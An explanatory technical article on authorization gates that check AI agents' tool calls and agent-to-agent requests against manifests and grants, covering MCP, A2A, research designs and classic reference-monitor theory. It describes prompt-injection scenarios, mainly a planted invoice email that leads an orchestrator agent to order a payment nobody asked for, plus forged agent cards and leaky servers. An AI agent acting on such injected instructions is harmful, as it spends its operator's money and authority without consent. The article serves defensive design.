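# Checking AI agents' requests against declared capability manifests

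## Agents, tools, manifests and the gate between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or other agents. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that reads a mailbox or sends a payment. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so an operator (the organisation that sets up and runs the agent) can put a separate component called a gate between the agent and whatever it calls. The gate compares each request with a written statement of what the requester may do, then allows or refuses it. Operating systems have controlled programs' access to files in much the same way for decades. Agents are harder to control this way because an agent's next action depends on the text its model has just read, some of which strangers may have written.

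### How a request travels

A language model only produces text, and the program around it carries out the actions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that writes documentation for source code. The user points the agent to a directory. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools (read a file, write a file, fetch a web page). The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads on the next round. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program stops it, for instance after a timeout. The model therefore reads any fetched web page in the same body of text as the user's instruction.

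*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. The definition rightly includes reads that look harmless because, as the review points out, an inbox can be a source of hostile instructions.

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a job and send each other work. For example, a company might handle supplier invoices with three agents. R, the inbox reader, can open the company's mail. P, the payments agent, holds the credential for the payment service. O, the orchestrator, takes instructions from the user, assigns work to R and P, and puts together the answer. R cannot pay anyone, and P cannot read mail. On some days the user asks O to pay the approved invoices, and on others only to summarize what has come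 in.

### What MCP and A2A carry

The three agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its maintainers now report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes three parties in MCP: the host is the application the user works with, the client is a connector inside the host that communicates with one server, and the server provides the tools.

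Two MCP messages matter most to a gate. A client sends `tools/list` to request the server's list of tools and `tools/call` to invoke one by name, with arguments. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. The schema for a weather tool might require a location in the form of a text string. Checking a call against the schema shows only whether the call is well formed. For example, if a payment tool's schema requires a recipient and an amount, a call can name any recipient and still pass the check.

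A tool definition can also carry annotations, which are hints about behaviour, such as whether the tool only reads data or whether it reaches outside systems. According to a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should assume that a tool without annotations may change things. Under the specification, clients should also distrust annotations unless they come from a server they already trust.

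Since July 2026 each request sent over the web also has to carry its method and tool name in the headers, outside the message body. Gateways can therefore route and authorize requests without opening the body, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). (A gateway is a gate that many agents share; a sidecar is a gate that runs as a separate process beside a single agent.) The arguments stay in the body unless the server's developer marks a parameter for copying into a header. The specification allows this only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so an amount that the schema types as a decimal number does not qualify. A gateway that reads only the standard headers can detect that P is calling the payment tool, but not who would get the money.

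Traffic between O, R and P goes over the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools, which have well-defined inputs and outputs (a calculator is its example), and A2A for agents. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation boils A2A down to four objects:

- An Agent Card is a file that names the agent and lists its abilities, its network address and the login method it expects from callers.
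- A Task is a unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history.
- A Message carries text, files or structured data.
- An Artifact is whatever the task produced.

O fetches R's card, sends a message that opens a task, and receives the summary as an artifact. Such cards are in ordinary commercial use. The software company Atlassian serves one for its agent Rovo at a public address that requires no login. Atlassian's *Agent Card schema* explains that outside agents fetch the card before they send any request.

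A2A assumes that agents are opaque to each other. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that agents publish their capabilities without having to expose their plans, tools or prompts. That suits companies that want to cooperate without opening up their systems. It also means that P learns why O is requesting a payment only if O includes the reason in the message, and P cannot check that reason independently.

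### Advertisement, requirements manifest, grant

Tool lists, cards, manifests and permission files are easy to confuse because each can be a short machine-readable file that lists actions. Different people write them, for different purposes.

An advertisement describes what a component offers. MCP's tool list and A2A's Agent Card are both advertisements, written for prospective callers. P's card might list two skills, paying an invoice and issuing a refund.

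A requirements manifest states which files, network addresses and stored secrets a component needs to run. Bühler and colleagues found no enforceable equivalent in MCP and built one for MCP servers, modeled on the permissions that Android apps declare. The manifest for P's payment server might list the bank's network address and one secret key.

The grant records who the operator allows to request what from whom, and under which conditions. It can be narrower than the other two documents. For example, P may offer refunds to anyone even though the operator never lets O request one.

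Real systems blur these distinctions. An MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes (named permissions attached to a credential) allow, so an advertisement can reflect a grant. But leaving a tool off the list does not by itself block calls to it, and the specification separately requires servers to implement access controls. In AgentBound, the enforcement engine applies the manifest directly, so the needs a developer declares become the enforced limits unless someone narrows the manifest first.

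The distinction between matching a manifest and being authorized matters most when a gate checks a component only against the component's own declaration. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a map server whose code quietly replaces the legitimate map service's address with another. A gate that held the server to a manifest listing only the legitimate address would refuse the network connection. This is especially useful against servers that change after somebody has approved them. But if the developer had listed both addresses, the server's behaviour would match its manifest. Because the same person wrote the code and the declaration, a match shows that the component is consistent, not that anyone with the right to decide has authorized its behaviour.

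The gap is even clearer for an advertisement. P's card advertises invoice payment, so every request to pay an invoice fits the card, regardless of who sends it or why. Xiong and colleagues make the general point that a capability contract can describe what a tool does and how to call it without establishing whether a given call is authorized or safe in context.

Signing an agent's card helps protect against forgery. In an article on A2A, the Agentic AI Foundation warns that a card arrives over the network, goes into a model's context and determines where the client sends its work, so a forged card can divert tasks to an impostor. It recommends treating cards as untrusted input and signing them. A valid signature ties P's card to its publisher but doesn't establish whether O may order a payment today.

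### The two parts of a gate

Security engineers usually split a gate into a decision point and an enforcement point. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer, allow or refuse. The enforcement point sits on the path of the request and blocks or forwards it accordingly. The two can run in one program or on different machines. (Surapani and colleagues write "authorization decision point" for the moment of the call, which is a different use of the phrase.)

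In MCP, the host is the natural enforcement point. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a host that intercepts a request to delete a file and holds it until a user or a policy approves it. A user who clicks "approve" is acting as the decision point. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and Gaire and colleagues report research finding that user approval is the main defence and often the only one.

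An enforcement point can only stop what passes through it, so every access must go through the check. Security writers call this requirement complete mediation. Many MCP servers don't meet it. Bühler and colleagues observe that these servers run as subprocesses of the agent on the user's own machine and inherit the agent's privileges. The host can monitor the messages sent to such a server, but not the files the server opens by itself. AgentBound therefore puts its engine between the server and the machine's resources.

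The rules also have to cover authorization, which determines whether a requester may do a particular thing. Authentication only establishes who is making the request. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), A2A 1.0 requires authorization checks on every operation, scoped to the caller. A caller who lists tasks, for example, gets back only the tasks it may see. P's operator still has to write down which payments O may order, and on whose behalf.

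### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

The oldest advice on what to write in a manifest is least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. The company in the example has followed this up to a point, since R has no access to money. Least privilege limits the damage when a component fails or turns hostile, but it helps less when someone else steers a component that has a permission for good reason.

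Norm Hardy named that second problem after an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. His paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

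The user had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler did, and nobody had broken into anything. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

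The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for a fault in login flows. A proxy server presents one identity to an outside service on behalf of many clients, and consent that a user gave for one client ends up covering another. Requiring separate consent for each client prevents this. The invoice case fits Hardy's broader sense of the term.

Language models are unusually easy to confuse in this way. In prompt injection, an agent reads some material and follows text in it as if it were an instruction from its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's model that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by having the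 database treat user input strictly as data. David C argues that no such fix may exist for language models, because a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, and he says only that the problem "may never be totally mitigated". He advises relying on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, which remains good advice even if better training makes injection rare.

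### A payment that the user did not ask for

The user asks O to summarize the week's invoices. One message in the inbox contains a request for a payment. The table lists the permissions that apply at each hop, assuming O's model treats the request as part of its task.

| Hop | Permission it uses | What the receiver can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| User to O: summarise the invoices | The user may instruct O | The user's login |
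| O to R: read and summarise new mail | O may send tasks to R | O's credential; R's card offers summaries |
| R to the mailbox: fetch messages | R may read the inbox | R's credential |
| R to O: the summary, payment text included | R may answer a task it received | The artifact belongs to O's task |
| O to P: pay this supplier | O may send payment tasks to P | O's credential; P's card offers payments |
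| P to the payment service: transfer the money | P may send payments | P's credential; the arguments fit the schema |

Every credential is genuine, and every request fits the receiver's advertisement. R need not have malfunctioned, since a faithful summary of a message containing a payment request will mention the payment. The failure occurs at the fifth hop, where O orders a payment for whoever wrote the email, using a standing permission it has because the user does want payments on other days. O is in the position of Hardy's compiler. P then becomes a second deputy, using its own authority at the payment service because O asked it to.

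Surapani and colleagues would have the gate consult two records at this point, one tracing authority (who delegated what to whom) and one tracing information (where the content behind the request came from). On the authority side, a grant tied to the task would have been enough to stop the payment. If a request for a summary permits O only to call R, the enforcement point in front of P refuses the payment even if O's credential is valid.

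Checking where the information came from is less straightforward. A provenance label, which records whether a value came from a trusted or an untrusted source, would show that the payment's recipient came from an email. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's material should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop this payment, but it would also stop most of the company's legitimate ones, because real suppliers email their invoices too. When the user does want invoices paid, the gate needs to compare the recipient and the amount with something outside the inbox, such as a list of approved suppliers.

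## How a gate checks a request, step by step

To compare a payment request with something outside the inbox, a gate needs a written record. Suppose the company's operator keeps two documents. One is P's manifest, which the operator has reviewed and adopted unchanged as the limit on what P may do at the payment service. The other is the grant that lets O ask P for payments.

| Field | P's manifest | Grant to O |
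|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent P, version 3.2 | Agent O |
| Tool or task | `send_payment` | The task "pay an invoice" |
| Resource | The company's payments account | The same account |
| Argument limits | Recipient A, B or C; at most 500 euros per payment | Recipient A or B; at most 200 euros per payment |
| Permitted callers | O | Users in the finance team |
| Permitted callees | The payment service | P |
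| Lifetime | Until the next version | One working day |
| Call budget | None | Ten calls |
| Signature | P's developer | The operator |

Few real formats have all of these fields. The manifest in AgentGuard, a Python library, names the agent and lists its permitted and forbidden tools, its data sources and the network addresses it may contact. It also caps the length of the agent's output and sets whether the agent may contact outsiders or start other agents, and whether and how far it may delegate. It has no field for argument values, lifetime or signature, so it could restrict P to the bank's address but not to 500 euros. Google Cloud's reference for A2A Agent Cards lists fields for identity, skills, login schemes and signatures, but no top-level field for amounts or call budgets. That is reasonable for an advertisement, but a gate cannot take its limits from the card.

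*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language that comes closer. Its sample grant for sending money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call and marks the recipient as an argument that needs checking, but the language has no field for a maximum amount. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system called SAGA, in which users write policies on which agents may contact which others, and access tokens enforce those policies.

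How a gate matches a field matters as much as whether the field exists. If a gate compared only the opening characters of a network address, it would accept a longer address that belongs to somebody else. AgentGuard therefore requires the scheme, host name and port to match exactly and lets only the path vary. It also treats an empty list of data sources as "none", whereas a carelessly written program might treat it as "no restriction".

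### Identifying the caller and checking the manifest

O now asks P to pay 180 euros to supplier A. The gate in front of P first has to establish that the request comes from O. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this as part of a set of security protocols that would run alongside MCP and A2A. Each side signs a fresh random number with its private key, and the other side checks the signature against the public key in a registry-issued identity card. Each number works only once and expires after 60 seconds, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of the exchange. The private key stays in a separate component that signs on the agent's behalf, so an attacker who controls O's model can request signatures but cannot copy the key. *InterSAGE* is a design paper and leaves benchmarks and detailed proofs to later publications.

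The gate must also check that the manifest it reads is the one the operator approved. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify this. Its remedies include signed manifests, fixed versions and stored hashes, which are short fingerprints of files that change whenever the files do. Under *ETDI* (2025), a proposed security extension to MCP, the client stores the version number and hash of each tool definition the user has approved. When the definition arrives again under the same version number, its hash must match the stored one. A newer version needs the user's approval, and an older one triggers a warning in the log because an old release with a known flaw still carries a valid signature.

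A host can also pin the publisher's key by recording it once and accepting only releases signed with it. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a release covers the manifest, the code and its dependencies together, so a developer cannot quietly change one of them. But a host that pins only the key accepts any later release the publisher signs, including one whose manifest declares more capabilities. For a payments agent, the operator is better off pinning the exact version as well and accepting the extra approvals.

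A signature on an Agent Card helps only if the client checks it. AG2's *Card Signing* documents signing and verification as separate options, and a developer has to turn on each one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of verification, the signature identifies its key and includes a web address for fetching the key set. A verifier that fetched keys from any address on a card would accept a forger's key, so it needs its own list of trusted addresses.

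Even a valid signature covers only the server's files. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* points out that a host usually starts a local MCP server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so a single process receives the inputs of every call. A correctly signed server can therefore keep data from one call and release it in a later one. Inspection before deployment may miss this if the code responsible is inactive at the time.

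*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a version of these checks that already runs in production. The host verifies each server's signed clearance, then allows only the tools on that server's permitted list. Each clearance covers a whole server, and the developers have not yet added clearance for individual tools or a way to revoke a clearance.

### ScopeGate: the tool and its arguments

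Once the gate knows who is calling and which rules apply, it can look at the request itself. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, gives a compact procedure called ScopeGate. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and some trusted context, and it runs through five stages in order:

1. Scope. The gate looks up the tool in the operator's policy and refuses if the policy does not list it. This catches misspelled variants and tools that the model has discovered for itself.
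2. Authorization. For each argument that the policy restricts, the gate checks that the value is in the allowed set.
3. Money ceiling. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Idempotency. Where the policy requires it, the trusted context must contain an idempotency key, an identifier that allows a repeat of the same operation to be recognised as a repeat.
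5. Default deny. The gate allows only calls that have passed every stage. An error anywhere in the procedure counts as a refusal.

The payment of 180 euros to A passes when O's grant is the policy, because the task is on the list, A is one of the two permitted recipients, 180 is between 0 and 200, and the surrounding program has supplied a key.

The third stage is worded this way because of a bug in an early prototype, which refused a payment if its amount was greater than the ceiling. The special numeric value NaN ("not a number") is not greater than anything, so a payment with NaN as its amount got through. Mellafe Zuvic found the bug in testing, and the current version requires proof that the amount is in range. Such checks should generally define what is acceptable, because a list of what is unacceptable will miss cases.

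The fourth stage does less than its name suggests, because the published algorithm tests only whether a key is present. Something else has to record used keys and block duplicates. The gate also can't safely rely on the tool to indicate whether repeating a request is harmless. MCP has an annotation for this, but Model Context Protocol describes it as a hint, like the others, with a default value of "no".

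ScopeGate depends on a policy that contains no model output. An injected email can change the recipient in O's request from A to D. If a model could also add names to the list of approved suppliers, the same email could change the list, and the check would compare one corrupted value with another. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bars model output from the policy at every stage, including offline drafting, and freezes the policy during a conversation. The company could not, for instance, let R build the supplier list by reading old invoices.

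The algorithm checks only the arguments that the policy mentions, so a free-text payment reference would pass regardless of its content. It does not check the caller's identity, so the operator would need a separate policy for each caller and a caller check before the algorithm runs. It also does not keep a record of earlier payments.

### AgentCap: seven conditions, a token and a second check

AgentCap takes more of the session into account and splits the work between two components. A policy engine decides whether to issue a capability token, and a gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. The engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

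1. The agent is not sandboxed, meaning that the system has not cut it off after earlier anomalies.
2. The requested capability exists in the operator's catalogue.
3. Each protected argument has acceptable provenance.
4. The intent that the agent declares is on the list for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the required threshold.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens, in the same session, for every capability that this one depends on. In the sample policy it must be able to read the balance before it can send money.
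7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with capabilities that the session already holds.

The token records the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared intent. It also contains its issue and expiry times, a call budget and a reference to the log entry for the decision. The engine signs all of these fields, so the gateway can verify them without contacting the engine.

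The gateway then checks what may have changed since the engine signed the token. It confirms that the token has not expired or been revoked and that it has budget left. It also confirms that the token names the agent presenting it and that the call matches the token's action and resource. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not list recipient or amount among the token's fields. The gateway can therefore confirm that P is making a transfer from the right account, but it appears to rely on the surrounding program, which the design trusts, to send the same recipient that the engine approved. An operator who wanted to rely less on that program could add a hash of the arguments to the token.

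#### Provenance labels

The third condition bears most directly on prompt injection. Whoever writes the policy marks some sources as trusted, typically the user's instruction and certain fields that the application controls. Free text that the agent retrieves counts as untrusted. The policy also names the arguments that need protection, such as a payment's recipient. During the session, AgentCap records which values came from which sources and refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted ones.

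A value that appears in an email is therefore acceptable as long as it also appears somewhere trusted. If the user writes "pay supplier A", A passes even though its invoice also came by email. If the application's own supplier list counts as trusted, A passes without the user naming it. D fails because it occurs only in the email. This rule is more usable than one that rejects everything from the inbox, but it depends on the labels. If the policy's author leaves a field unlabelled, an injected value in that field can pass the check.

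#### Declared intent

The fourth condition gives limited protection because the model chooses which intent to declare, although the operator decides which intents go with each capability (the sample lists paying a bill and sending a payment). If the user has asked only for a summary, an O or P whose model has followed an injected request can still declare "pay a bill" and pass the check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the declaration doesn't prove good behaviour. It ties a token to one declared purpose, so an agent can't obtain the token for one purpose and use it for another. Investigators can also use a log of declared intents.

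In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), whoever starts the session declares its intent, rather than the model. This declaration is fixed at the outset and states the objective, the resources and actions it permits, and any resources it rules out. Exclusions override all permissions. If a user opened a session to summarise mail, the session would not permit payments, whatever the model declared. The user or the application therefore has to know at the start what the job will need.

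#### What the session remembers

Some requests are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can send the documents out without exceeding either permission. AgentCap's seventh condition prevents a session from holding both permissions at once. Muruaga's system compares each new action with those already taken in the session and refuses any that would complete a prohibited pair or longer sequence. It leaves checking individual argument values to other software, so the company would still need something like ScopeGate to enforce the 200-euro limit.

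AgentCap's trust score is another kind of memory. By default it starts at 0.8 and loses 30 percent with each anomaly, and a refusal by the gate counts as an anomaly. Three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274, and below 0.3 the sample policy revokes all the agent's tokens and sandboxes it. A normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample grant for sending money requires a score of 0.8, so a single refusal at the starting score would block payments until 79 normal outcomes had followed. That is harsh for an honest mistake, such as a mistyped supplier name, and an operator would probably want a lower threshold or a faster recovery.

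### Decision, forwarding, log and response

Besides allowing or denying a request, a gate can require approval for it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which sits between an MCP client and its servers, has this option. The company could use it for payments between 200 and 500 euros, which O is not allowed to order but someone on the finance team might approve.

When a gate refuses a request, it can report the reason. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a research system, stops at the first condition that fails (such as an unknown or revoked capability, the wrong holder, or a purpose outside the grant) and records it. Its designers point out that precise reasons make policies easier to debug and can help the agent find a permitted alternative. Precise reasons also help attackers. Muruaga's threat model assumes an adversary who watches which actions succeed to find the limits. One compromise would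 be to log the full reason and return a less detailed refusal to the agent.

When the gate approves a request, it forwards that request and records the decision. In AgentCap, the same branch of the program makes the decision and writes the log entry, so the entry always matches the decision. InterSAGE logs each action with its parameters, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry, then signs the entry. Altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. But deleting the newest entries would leave the rest of the chain intact, which is a good reason to follow Zou and colleagues' suggestion to periodically register the latest hash with an outside timestamping service.

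The payment service's reply also passes through the gate. MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, and under the June version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients should validate structured results against it. Like the input schema check, this tests only form. A well-formed reply can still contain hostile text, so the gate has to label the reply before any value from it appears in a later request. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* examines systems that label a reply mainly by which tool produced it and what went into the current call. This works only if the reply depends on the current call alone. A server that has stored confidential data from an earlier call can return it in a reply that the system labels public.

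### Passing authority to another agent

So far O has asked P to act, and P has used its own authority at the payment service. AgentCap also lets an agent hand over part of its authority by deriving a child token from its own. For a parent with action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry time *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child's values (marked with a prime) must satisfy

*a′ = a*, *r′ = r*, *b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e*, *d′ < d*.

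A child token allows the same action on the same resource as its parent, with no more calls and no more time. Depth is the number of further delegations allowed. It must fall at every step, so a token with a depth of 3 can be passed down a chain of at most three more holders. These rules are a strict form of attenuation, the principle that delegated authority may shrink but never grow.

Each delegator signs the token it passes on. When the last holder presents its token, the gateway works back along the chain to the policy engine. At each hop, it checks the signature, the inequalities and whether anyone has revoked the token. If any check fails, the presented token is invalid, so revoking O's token also disables everything O has handed out. Revocation can take time to reach an agent that is working offline. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture, therefore proposes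 including the longest delay the operator will tolerate in each delegation record and giving risky capabilities short lifetimes.

Under AgentCap's rule, a token's holder may pass on fewer calls, such as one instead of five, but cannot restrict who receives a transfer. For example, the holder cannot narrow "transfers from this account" to "transfers from this account to A".

#### Intersecting two manifests

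When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, AgentGuard combines their manifests. It keeps the tools, data sources and addresses that both manifests permit, forbids any tool that either one forbids, and takes the smaller of the two output limits. The result can be narrower than either manifest, so delegation can remove individual tools or addresses, which AgentCap's equalities do not allow. AgentGuard also takes the smaller of the two delegation depths, but does not subtract one. If both manifests set the depth to 3, the result is 3, and the same may happen at the next hop. Something outside this function has to count the hops to ensure that the chain ends.

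*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to a whole chain. It defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of every unexpired grant along the chain, so a capability remains only if every agent in the chain holds it. This is safe, but it works badly when agents have different jobs. O should not call the bank, so its manifest does not list `send_payment`. The intersection of O's tools and P's therefore contains no payment tool, and P cannot do its job. The operator could add the tool to O's manifest, but a gate that applied the manifest would then also let O call the bank directly.

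*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* suggests that when an agent further down the chain needs a permission its caller lacks, it should get a new grant from an independent authority. In the invoice company, the operator provides this grant by giving P the power to pay, while giving O only the right to ask. The gate then intersects the limits on the payment itself. O's limit is 200 euros and P's is 500, so the payment can be at most 200 euros, and it can go only to A or B, the recipients that both documents permit.

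#### Testing for a subset

InterSAGE uses a different test when an agent presents a manifest for a tool. The manifest lists the permissions the tool needs, and the agent's identity card sets the limit on what the agent may ever do. If the tool needs any permission outside that limit, the verifier rejects the manifest. The verifier also checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the manifest names only this agent and has not expired or been revoked.

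Suppose a new accounting tool needs to read balances and send transfers, but an agent may only read balances. The subset test rejects the tool. An intersection would let the agent start with permission to read balances, but the tool would fail later when it tried to make a transfer. Rejection gives the operator a clearer signal, while intersection keeps part of the tool working. Zou and colleagues use both. When two agents open a session, they receive the intersection of their boundaries, which the responding agent's policy may narrow further. Passing the subset test shows only that an agent could be allowed to use the tool.

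### Deciding the payment requests

Two gates decide the following requests using the two documents at the start of this section. The gate in front of P applies O's grant, and the gate in front of the payment service applies P's manifest.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R asks P to pay A | Refuse | P accepts payment tasks only from O |
| O asks P to pay 180 euros to D | Refuse | D is not among O's permitted recipients |
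| O asks P to pay 450 euros to A | Refuse | O's limit is 200 euros |
| O asks P to pay 180 euros to A, on a forged invoice | Allow | Every field of the grant is satisfied |

R's request fails before the gate looks at the amount. Only the list of permitted callers stands in its way.

The first gate would reject the payment to D. If that gate were missing, the second would still reject it, because D is not in P's manifest either.

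The gate at the payment service would not stop the request for 450 euros, since A is one of P's recipients and 450 is below P's limit of 500. Only the gate in front of P can identify O, whose limit is lower, as the source of the request. A company that checked requests to its tools but not messages between agents would create a confused deputy, because O could use P's higher limit by asking P to pay. AgentCap's principle that a message between agents carries no authority does not help here, because P would apply for a token in its own name and O's limit would not be considered.

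The forged invoice gets through because nothing in the grant is false. A is an approved supplier, and 180 euros is an ordinary amount. But A never delivered anything, and no field in either document records deliveries. If "recipient A" means a specific bank account that the operator has entered, the grant still limits the damage, because the money goes to the real supplier and the company can ask for it back. If "A" is only a name, and P takes the account number from the invoice, the forger chooses where the money goes.

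Provenance labels would not change the result. The recipient is on the trusted supplier list. The amount appears only in the invoice. The operator could protect that argument too, but the gate would then refuse every genuine invoice whose amount the user had not typed in. To distinguish genuine invoices from false ones, the gate needs a trusted record of what the company ordered, such as a purchase-order system that the agents cannot write to.

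### Six payments and a total

Suppose that O makes six such requests, each with a different forged invoice. The gate allows them all, because each payment of 180 euros is within the 200-euro limit and six calls are within the budget of ten. The account loses 1,080 euros, and the grant would permit up to 2,000 euros. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because each request gets its own token. Idempotency keys don't either, because the requests are separate operations, not repeats.

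The operator can add a limit on total spending, say 600 euros a day. The first three payments bring the sum to 540. The gate refuses the fourth because it would bring the sum to 720, and it refuses the fifth and sixth for the same reason.

The gate has to keep a running balance of the total. A ceiling written into each token does not limit the total, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* about an existing protocol that passes such a ceiling down the chain. Two agents can each hold a valid token for up to 600 euros and together spend 1,200. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the combined budgets of all the children stay within what the parent has left. It also requires the accounting to be atomic, meaning that the gate cannot process another request between reading the balance and changing it.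 Otherwise, if two requests for 180 euros arrived when 240 remained, the gate could approve both.

The gate also has to set the money aside before it forwards the request. Suppose the third payment goes out and no reply comes back. A gate that treats silence as failure returns the 180 euros to the balance, which rises from 60 to 240, and then approves a fourth payment. If the third was merely slow and completes after all, the company has paid 720 euros from a budget of 600, although each step looked correct at the time. Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping the uncertain amount in quarantine until there is authenticated evidence of what happened. After the lost reply, the account would stand at

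60 available + 180 quarantined + 360 spent = 600,

and the fourth payment would have to wait. If no evidence ever arrives, the system can write the amount off for good, but the passage of time alone never makes it spendable again. The price is that the gate will sometimes refuse a payment the company could have afforded.

A similar drawback arises when two gates share the budget and lose contact with each other. Zhu and Wang argue that both can safely keep approving payments only if the operator has divided the money between them beforehand. If each gate has 300 euros, it can approve one payment of 180 euros but must refuse a second. The company can then make only two such payments that day, although the whole budget would have covered three.

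## Theory: what a boundary check can and cannot guarantee

A gate can apply every rule in its grant correctly and still protect nothing if requests can bypass it or if someone can change its rules. Computer scientists worked out the conditions for a reliable check in the 1970s and have since proved some limits that apply to every gate.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write programs. An agent with valid credentials that has followed an injected instruction is in a similar position.

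The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of authorized uses. The list can be a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts), a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the invoice company's matrix, O's row would have "pay an invoice" in P's column.

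A working monitor has to meet three conditions:

- It is tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, its decisions mean nothing.
- It is always invoked. If some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security mechanism, so they too have to be tamper-proof and open to verification.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

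Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify.

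For agents, a local MCP server that opens files without passing through the gate is an exempt program, so the operator has to trust its code as much as the gate's. A gate that uses a language model to make decisions fails the size condition, because nobody can test the model's output for every possible input. ScopeGate's five stages are short enough to check by hand, but the libraries and operating system they depend on are not.

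Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned similar ideas into design principles. One is complete mediation, which the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* describes as the core of access control today. They also argue that a protection mechanism should be small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use never tries the forbidden paths and a mistake that opens one can go unnoticed for years. Attack exercises are a weaker substitute for this inspection. Anderson pointed out that they can reveal a flaw, but a failed attempt to break in leaves the system's security unknown.

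A reference monitor enforces whatever the matrix contains, so even a perfect monitor would enforce a bad grant. It also relies on other measures to identify users and protect their communications with the system.

### A formal definition of the confused deputy

A perfect reference monitor would not have stopped Hardy's compiler either, because the operating system did check the write to the billing file, and the compiler had permission. Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to another directory, but users had good reasons to ask for that. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but the directory's name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files in that directory were sensitive as well. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave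 the compiler an extra permission.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the problem formally. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), where *o* is an operation and *r* a resource. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that

1. *U* does not have (*o*, *r*),
2. *D* has (*o*, *r*),
3. *U* sends *D* a request, and
4. *D* carries out (*o*, *r*) as a consequence of that request.

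Taken literally, these four conditions also cover cases that are not attacks. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file whenever somebody ran it, and users had no right to that file either. Similarly, a customer who asks a payment company to move money usually has no direct access to the banking system.

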